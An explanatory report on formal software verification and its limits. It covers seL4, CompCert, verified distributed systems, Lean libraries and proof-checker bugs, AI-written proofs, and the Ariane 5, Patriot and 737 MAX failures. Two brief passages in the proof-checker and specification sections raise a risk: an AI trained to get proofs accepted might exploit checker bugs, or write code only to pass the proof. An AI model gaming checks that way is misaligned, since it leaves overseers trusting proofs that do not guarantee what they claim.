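Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in January 2018, shows how serious this gap can be. It mainly affected Intel chips. When a program tried to read the kernel's memory, the processor blocked the read, but only after it had briefly used the forbidden value in other calculations. Those calculations changed which data was in the cache, so the program could recover the value by timing its own later reads.

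The seL4 team had proved an invariant that the kernel's memory always appears in every program's address space, where only the processor's permission check protects it. Meltdown exploited exactly this arrangement. It is convenient, and safe if the processor fully enforces its permissions, but on a chip with the Meltdown flaw, a program could read the kernel's memory without violating any theorem about the C code. seL4 had no confidentiality proof for Intel processors, so Meltdown did not contradict one, but a proof based on the usual model of the processor would not have prevented the attack.

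### Attacks on a helicopter and a drone

Most of the software on a computer that uses seL4 has no proof of correctness. The kernel is meant to keep a fault or an attack in one part of that software from spreading to the others. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

Boeing engineers, who were not experts in formal verification, rebuilt the mission software of an unmanned helicopter on top of seL4. They divided it into compartments that could communicate with each other only where the design required it. In February 2017, the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while attackers' software ran on its mission computer. One attack came from rogue camera software and another from an infected USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight.

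In 2021, DARPA invited attendees at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, to try to take over a drone that used seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

These trials are good evidence that a small verified core can limit the damage from unverified software. They are weaker evidence that the whole aircraft was secure, since the attackers had limited time and nobody had proved the complete system safe. The kernel also cannot correct a program's own mistakes. If the flight-control software had calculated the wrong course, seL4 would have passed on its commands.

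Companies now use seL4 in products, including electric cars that the Chinese manufacturer NIO has sold since 2024. Adoption has been slow because seL4 comes with no file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser writes that most successful projects have involved seL4's creators or several graduates of his university.

### AI-written proofs

Most of the human effort on seL4 went into writing proofs that a computer could check, which makes the work well suited to AI. A wrong proof does no harm, because the proof checker, Isabelle, rejects it and the AI can try again.

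In an early test called Selene, language models proved at most 27% of 340 theorems taken from the seL4 proofs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a newer system, AutoReal-Prover, proved 341 of 660, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% for a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools, which repair steps that Isabelle rejects and complete the easier parts.

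Each test used a different set of theorems, so the increase from 27% to 77.6% is only a rough guide to progress. The tests were also easier than the original project because people had already written the theorems, including the invariants, and knew that each one had a proof. The seL4 team had to discover which invariants were true and useful.

Newer projects have used AI for more of the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the project most comparable to seL4, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. If both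 researchers worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the proofs specific to seL4.

The xv6 proof covers some things that the seL4 proofs omit, including start-up, assembly language and several processor cores running at once. The agents also had to work with a kernel not designed to be easy to verify. They found 11 bugs in it and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor. However, the proof does not cover confidentiality or guarantee that programs keep making progress.

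The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker confirmed that the proof was valid, so the two researchers did not need to read it. They still had to design the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

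## Bugs found in verified compilers and distributed systems

After finishing its proof, the seL4 team found small defects in the parts the proof did not cover. Outside researchers have since searched other verified programs for bugs the proofs missed. Their results are useful evidence because these researchers had not written the proofs and were trying to break the programs.

### CompCert and the Csmith study

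A compiler translates the source code people write into machine instructions. If it makes a mistake, a correct program can misbehave, and reading the source code won't reveal why. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the theorem guarantees that the output behaves as the source code requires if CompCert succeeds in compiling the program and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array.

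*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing CompCert and ten other compilers. The researchers wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs. Each program does arbitrary calculations and prints a number computed from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug.

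This works only if each program has a single correct answer. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour where a compiler may choose between several results. Csmith therefore checks each code fragment as it generates it and discards any that would make the answer ambiguous.

Voting also fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong answer. They suggested this was because most bugs were in optimisation, where compilers represent programs in very different ways.

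The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, for less than $1,000 each. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, both widely used compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert's mistranslations were in a different place, however. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, which rewrites a program to make it faster. In CompCert this part has a proof, and about six years of processor time revealed no wrong translations there. Six bugs that produced wrong results were in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. One affected this expression:

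−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. The code CompCert produced returned 0 because the compiler had treated both values as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into a very large positive number. The proved stages then faithfully translated the wrong comparison.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One type of instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an offset of −44,432, which does not fit. The theorem was true of the processor as described, but real PowerPC chips cannot run such an instruction. The assembler, which runs next, rejected the instruction.

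CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a later bug in a part of the front end that still had no proof. When a program had two arrays with the same name, CompCert could measure the wrong one and reserve three bytes instead of four.

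Engineers still trust CompCert with critical software. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in nuclear plant safety systems, whose engineers avoid all of CompCert's unproved extensions.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that cooperate over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one computer fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. Protocols are hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all.

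Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with computer-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes, and checked each system for bugs known in other systems. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk.

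One specification bug was in IronFleet. Suppose a program asks a server to add one to a counter, receives no reply and sends the request again. The server should recognise the repeat and increase the counter only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not include handling repeats.

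IronFleet also had a bug in its build tool that let any program pass verification. The tool ran the verifier on each file and searched the output for the number of errors. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the verifier printed that there were no errors, then that the prover had died, but the build tool read only the first message. This happened in practice because IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries that made it crash.

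In Verdi's shim layer, the server saved a complete copy of its data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. The developers had assumed that a crash could not interrupt this sequence.

Another Verdi crash occurred in code generated directly from the proved program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not bound its memory use.

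For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of serious bug reports for four unverified distributed systems, and all four had protocol bugs. This suggests that proof prevented a kind of mistake that experienced teams still make, although the unverified systems had more features and far more users. But protocol bugs made up only 12 of the 555 reports (about 2%), so proving only the protocol would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place. Most of the others concerned data storage and management tools.

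### Recent bugs in verified libraries

AI tools have made this kind of search much less work. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data below a certain size returns the original data. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told a Claude agent to look for bugs. The agent ran the library about 106 million times on altered files.

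The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the ZIP archive reader, which no theorems covered. The file specified an enormous size for its data, and the program tried to reserve that much memory.

The agent also found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more.

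Neither bug makes the compression theorem false. The theorem is weak enough that a "compressor" that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. It also does not cover files that the library did not create, so the lack of memory errors on altered files is probably due more to the safety of the Lean language than to the theorem.

A dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux produced clearer examples of faulty specifications. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, on behalf of the library's developer, Cryspen, that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported two errors in a specification and one in a proof.

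One of the specification errors is in a formula in ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The formula multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, it should add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification always added 1,664, which is correct for a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. When x = 0 and d = 1, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

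The program used the right formula, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody noticed the mismatch because Cryspen had configured the verifier to accept that part of the proof without checking it. The same practice let through a false claim in another part, that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed both parts as verified.

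*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later extended Symbolic Software's list to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

### Bugs in proof checkers

Lean's core checker, which decides whether a proof is valid, has had bugs too. On 22 July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit it to make Lean accept any statement, true or false. Lean's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was not affected.

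Six days later, Lean (2026) announced a fix for another bug that did get past the recommended procedure. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, showed that one proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. A second checker gives good protection against accidents, but less against someone who looks for a weakness in each. In August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) publicly described a way to make Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1.

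Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's core checker. Lean has an option to accept the output of compiled code, which is faster than working through the logic. For a request for a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, the compiled code returned the whole text, while the logical definition gave an empty one. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean lists the reliance on the compiler if a user asks what a proof assumes.

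It is unclear how much bugs in verification tools matter in practice. Monniaux and Boulmé report that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the checker used for CompCert. They consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one and that review and testing would then miss it. Donaldson, who has helped find bugs in verification tools, is not fully convinced that they are dangerous (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). But training an AI system to produce proofs that a checker accepts would reward it for exploiting the checker's bugs, so Monniaux and Boulmé's argument about accidents may not apply.

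### Whether the remaining faults are easier to find

The faults fall into five groups, according to what the proof failed to guarantee.

| Location of the fault | Examples | Was the proved statement false? |
|---|---|---|
| Code without a proof | CompCert's front end, Verdi's saved copies, lean-zip's archive reader | No, it did not cover this code |
| Assumptions about the machine or runtime | CompCert's PowerPC description, Verdi's memory use, Lean's memory allocation | No, but the assumptions did not always hold |
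| Specification | IronFleet's repeated requests, libcrux's rounding | No for IronFleet, which asked for too little; libcrux's proof was never checked |
| Proof that the tools did not check | IronFleet's build tool, libcrux's 12-bit numbers | Yes for libcrux, possibly for programs built with IronFleet's tool |
| Proof checker | Lean's core checker | Possibly, if someone exploited the bug |

Proof nearly eliminated mistakes in the code it covered. The remaining risk was in the specifications, the assumptions and the code around the proof. Bhargavan replies that this leaves reviewers with much less to examine. His main example is HACL*, an older cryptographic library with 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly code. Its developers found errors in the specifications twice in nine years. Bugs appeared more often in the 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, which is about 1% the size of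 the generated code.

The bugs in distributed systems support this reply. All 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in or around specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools. These parts were typically a few hundred lines long, and testing tools that the researchers built for them could detect 13 of the bugs. People had still made mistakes there at an ordinary rate. If these parts came to 500 lines in each of the three systems, 16 bugs would be about 11 per thousand lines, similar to Microsoft's figure for code during testing.

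Specifications are not always short. Donaldson cites figures of about 6,000 lines for the CompCert compiler and 4,000 for the formal descriptions of the languages it translates between. Trusting a Lean proof also means trusting the Lean runtime and the operating system, and nobody can review those quickly.

Even a short specification can go unread. The wrong constant in libcrux was in a single line, just below the formula it was correct for, and it stayed there for 18 months. IronFleet's omission was harder to see, and Fonseca and colleagues did not notice it at first. They suggest testing specifications by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether the proof fails. Their tool made random changes to the program, and for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find one that exposed the omission.

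The specification errors in IronFleet and libcrux did not make either program misbehave, because the programmers had written the correct code. Such an error can cause a failure only if the code contains a matching mistake. A matching mistake is more likely when the code is derived directly from the specification, as in the B method, or when programmers implement requirements faithfully, as they did with a bad one for the A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. It would also be more likely if an AI system wrote code only to pass the proof.

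## Failures outside the assumed operating conditions: Ariane 5, Patriot and the 737 MAX

The evidence behind an assurance claim covers only the system's operating envelope, the conditions engineers designed and checked it for. For example, CompCert's theorem does not apply to programs with undefined behaviour, and the seL4 proofs do not apply to a kernel running on several processor cores.

An assurance claim therefore has the form "while conditions stay inside the envelope, the system fails at most this often". How often it fails overall also depends on the rest of the time:

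overall rate = (share of time inside × rate inside) + (share of time outside × rate outside).

Suppose a system fails once in a billion hours under its assumed operating conditions. If it spends one hour in a million outside those conditions, and fails in half of those hours, it fails about once in two million hours overall. That is 500 times the failure rate under the assumed conditions. More testing or proof under those conditions would barely change the overall rate.

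### The first Ariane 5 launch

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, swerved off course about 30 seconds after lift-off and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software reused from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Two guidance units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's orientation and movement, and one was ready to take over if the other failed. The software's alignment function calibrated the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

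Leaving the function running had been useful on earlier Ariane rockets. If controllers halted the countdown in the last few seconds, a new alignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they might miss the launch window. With the function still running, they could restart the countdown quickly, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. Its developers kept it anyway, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked well.

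The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. The conversion failed and the backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the airflow began to tear it apart, and its self-destruct system fired as designed.

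The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They had identified seven variables at risk but added checks for only four, because checks use processor time and the target was to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They left the other three unchecked because they believed each was physically limited or had a large safety margin.

They were right about Ariane 4, because its horizontal velocity could not push the value over the limit while the function was running. However, the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to confirm this. The source code did not record the reasoning, so later reviewers could not easily see that it depended on which rocket was used.

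The project's partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the guidance units, and nobody tested the units on that trajectory. In full-flight simulations, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the problem.

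The unchecked conversion was a fault in the code, but it destroyed the rocket only because the specification required a unit to shut down after any software error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware failures, which a second unit can handle, but a fault in the program affects both units. The value being converted was useless by then, so the software could have ignored it and kept sending guidance data. Among its 14 recommendations, the board asked that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that reviewers identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives.

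Formal verification would have helped only indirectly. To prove that the conversion could never fail, an engineer would have had to state a maximum horizontal velocity. The proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's maximum, so someone would still have had to compare that number with Ariane 5's trajectory.

### The Patriot clock error

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence missile battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's auditors, explains why.

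Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected crews to move it often to avoid detection and to run it for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and searched only a small area, called the range gate, around that point. The prediction depended on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second. The program multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds.

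In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, which never ends, just as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The computer cut it off after 23 digits. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

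A Scud travelling at 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, covers about 575 metres in that time. GAO gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, as do its figures for shorter running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

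After about 20 hours, the radar's range gate had shifted too far for the system to track a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. If the crew had run it for only four hours, as the designers might have expected, the shift would have been less than 30 metres.

This arithmetic does not by itself explain the failure, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both pulse times are wrong by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres.

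The auditors' account does not explain why the errors failed to cancel, but Skeel does in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. To cope with fast missiles, he reports, programmers had earlier added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the about half a dozen places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of 0.34 seconds. Skeel does not say who told him this.

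If he is right, the Patriot had an ordinary coding fault, and short running times would have hidden it.

On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours, but Army officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

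The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting would have fixed the tracking but might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT) wrote in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first of two crashes that MCAS was needed to meet certification rules and to make the MAX feel similar enough to the previous model that pilots would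 not need simulator training.

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight, where tests had shown that the stabiliser needed to move further, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit. Boeing did not update all its safety documents, and the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

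On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", which allows one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have set a limit 100 times stricter and required a formal analysis of what a single failure could do.

The sensors were fairly reliable. In more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings during or soon after take-off, about one in ten million hours, mostly caused by sensor failures. World of Aviation (2019) reproduces the investigators' conclusion that relying on one sensor had "met all certification requirements".

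The "major" rating depended on how pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, begin to respond within three seconds, and use switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back. Its engineers and test pilots decided that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would undo each movement before the next.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabiliser move on its own, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause this in flight. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that the simulator pilots got none of the other alerts such a reading produces. It is also unclear how much movement they experienced. Boeing reported that pilots had evaluated the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees and rated it minor, but KNKT found that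 the simulator tests never reached that angle.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off from Denpasar in a MAX with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, which was to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. By then MCAS had activated 12 times. The crew then flew on to Jakarta.

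A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully undo the last few movements. Near the end, they were pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, killing 157 people. The crew cut off the motor, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest they later turned the motor back on, after which MCAS activated again.

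In both crashes, MCAS did what its specification required when the sensor reported a high angle of attack. The first three safety issues in the FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. As at Warsaw, checking the code against its requirements would not have revealed the problem, because all three were design decisions.

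Boeing also made an error in carrying out the design, so the aircraft lacked an intended alert for disagreement between the two sensors. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the problem harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose. The pilots' manuals also did not describe MCAS, because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed.

### Errors found on Voyager and Galileo

Three famous accidents cannot show how common such problems are. For broader evidence, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors that testers had found while assembling and testing the systems of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft (*Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, 1993).

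The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft most often arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because programmers had misunderstood how their software interacted with the rest of the system. Ariane 5 had both problems. Its specification left out the new trajectory, and its main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data.

Lutz's results support Rushby's view that dangerous failures of flight software come mostly from requirements. They probably exaggerate the pattern, because programmers usually find many simple coding mistakes when they test each part separately, before combining them. Her study also gives some reason for optimism, because testers found the errors she studied before any could cause an accident.

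### What makes an operating envelope usable

An operating envelope can protect people if engineers can state its limits, someone can detect when the system goes outside them, and a safe response is available when that happens. The three systems met these requirements to different degrees.

| System | How well people had stated the limit | Sign that the system had left the envelope | Safer response |
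|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Not at all | A number too large to convert | Ignore the number and keep sending guidance data |
| Patriot | Vaguely, as "very long run times" | Hours on the system's clock | Restart the computer |
| 737 MAX | As assumptions about pilots, not tested with the other alerts | Two sensors that disagreed by 20 degrees or more | Stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser |

In each case, the equipment already had the information needed to detect the problem. A few lines of code could have compared the MAX's sensor readings or warned a Patriot crew after ten hours of continuous operation. Ariane 5's software did detect its error immediately, but it responded by shutting down. That response is safe on a railway, where the train can stop, but not on a rocket in flight.

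A safe response may also be available only for a short time. Switching off the MAX's stabiliser motor works best while the aircraft is still balanced. A Patriot crew can restart its computer safely only if no missile arrives in the next 90 seconds.

Some limits are much easier to monitor than others. A computer can count hours, and a driverless car can check whether it is inside its permitted area, but it is harder for a computer to detect whether a pilot has understood what is happening.

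One objection is that engineers cannot write down an assumption they have not noticed, and they often learn a system's true operating limits only when something fails. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers had handled thousands of potential problems and that this kind of error was hard to spot.

Even an accident may reveal only some of the conditions under which a system fails. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued new instructions in which it described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to cut off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew cut it off when the aircraft was already out of balance, and could not recover.

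No list of limits is likely to be complete, as the objection says, but people could have learned more beforehand than it suggests. A feasible ground test would have exposed Ariane 5's problem. The Army had the Israeli data on the Patriot. Lion Air had a warning the night before its crash, although that night's captain did not mention in his report that the control column had shaken or that he had cut off the motor. The important test or warning is easier to pick out afterwards. The Ariane programmers had looked at the right variable and wrongly decided that it was safe.

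Engineers can also prepare for problems they have not foreseen. Comparing two sensors can reveal a false reading whatever its cause, and a train can stop when a message is missing for any reason. Without such a general response, engineers depend more on having listed the right limits in advance, or on getting another attempt. The Ariane 5 board could recommend adding trajectory data to the specifications because there were more rockets to launch.

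## Why high assurance has stayed with small, stable systems

The software with the best records so far is small, changes slowly, or both. Linux, the kernel that runs most servers and every Android phone, is large and changes constantly. Version 7.2 has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, by sk, reports about the same total from four counting tools, although that total includes files that are not code. Linux is therefore about 100 times the size of the Shuttle's program and 5,000 times the size of seL4.

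More than half of Linux consists of drivers for particular devices, so no single computer uses all of it. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that each new version adds about 400,000 lines. Linux therefore gains nearly as much code about every two months as the Space Shuttle's software contained in total.

The table compares Linux with the earlier cases and with the program that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses to decide who may access what. Costs are in 2025 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. The adjustment roughly doubles the Shuttle's 1996 figure and raises seL4's 2014 figure by about a third.

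| System | Lines of code | Effort | Cost per line | Faults after release | Rate of change | Operating envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle primary software, 1996 | 420,000 | 260 people, for maintenance | $170 a year | One in each of the last three versions | About a tenth per release | One type of spacecraft |
| Level A airliner software | Varies | 3 to 12 lines per day | $25 to $200, certification only, not adjusted | Not published | Slow | Flight conditions foreseen in the requirements, with pilots on board |
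| Paris Métro Line 14 | 86,000 | Not published | Not published | None reported | Still version 1.0 after ten years | One railway line, with a safe state |
| seL4 | 8,700 | 23 person-years, with correctness proof | $490 | None known in verified code | Gradual, with new proofs each time | Listed processors, one core |
| AWS authorization engine | 2,751 | Four years, staff numbers not published | Not published | No incident at launch, later count not published | Continual | Requests to one company's services |
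| Linux | 43 million | Not known | Not known | Probably thousands | 400,000 lines added per version | Almost any computer |

The costs are not comparable, because the Shuttle figure is for a year's maintenance and the seL4 figure is the one-time cost of building the kernel and proving it correct. The fault counts are not comparable either, because far more people use Linux and look for its bugs.

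### Interactions between parts

One explanation is that the parts of a program can affect each other, so the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could interact, and one with 100 parts has 4,950.

Tools that automatically check every possible state of a program have a harder problem, because the number of states multiplies with each part. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Donaldson describes ways to skip combinations that are equivalent to others, but the saving depends on the system's structure. It can be enormous if many identical computers are all connected to each other, but is small if they form a ring.

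Some evidence from seL4 supports this explanation. The length of its proofs grew roughly with the square of the size of the statements being proved, and *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that effort rose in proportion to proof length.

In the railway programs built with the B method, by contrast, the number of proof obligations per line did not rise with size. Line 14 had about 340 per thousand lines of Ada. A project of 158,000 lines had about 280, and the controllers for the Roissy airport shuttle, about twice the size of Line 14 at 186,000 lines, had about 330. If interactions had multiplied with size, Roissy's figure should have been about twice Line 14's. Obligations are only a rough guide to effort, and signalling software has an unusually simple safety property, but these projects show that a program can double in size without becoming harder to prove per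 line.

It seems to matter more how much of a program's surroundings the specification has to describe. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test of whether language models can repair real software and prove the repair correct, compares several specifications for the same one-line fix. Checking took 3.5 seconds when the specification described a single object, and 19.9 seconds when it also described permission to use the object and both ways the code could finish.

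### The length of specifications

A specification as long as the program may contain as many mistakes, and writing it takes work. The measured lengths of specifications vary widely.

For *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), researchers wrote ten small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The specifications and proofs were 1.14 times as long as the code and tests. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification: Specification is the New Bottleneck* (2012) cites a ratio of three to one for part of Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one computer. By contrast, Lean reports that the formal model of Cedar, AWS's language for writing access rules, is about a tenth as long as the production code.

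These figures include the intermediate claims that make up much of what people write for a verifier. The verifier checks those claims, so people need to review only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. For the xv6 teaching kernel, which has 6,657 lines of code, Kaashoek and Zeldovich counted 4,627 lines of such definitions. Only 1,591 of those lines state what the system should do, and the rest describe memory, devices and the initial contents of the disk. The definitions also depend on a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines.

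Long specifications are therefore common but sometimes avoidable. They better explain why verifying a kernel takes so much work than why nobody has verified most other software.

### Evidence that expires when the code changes

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that formal verification would fail because programs change. They wrote that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that was sure to stay the same, but that real programs need constant modification. They saw no reason why verifying the new version would be easier than verifying the original.

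The evidence mostly supports them. Updating seL4's proof after one modest change took a person-year. Automatic verifiers are also sensitive to irrelevant edits, which can change the course of their trial-and-error search for a proof. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. At AWS, such failures became more common as one verified program grew, and eventually delayed its release.

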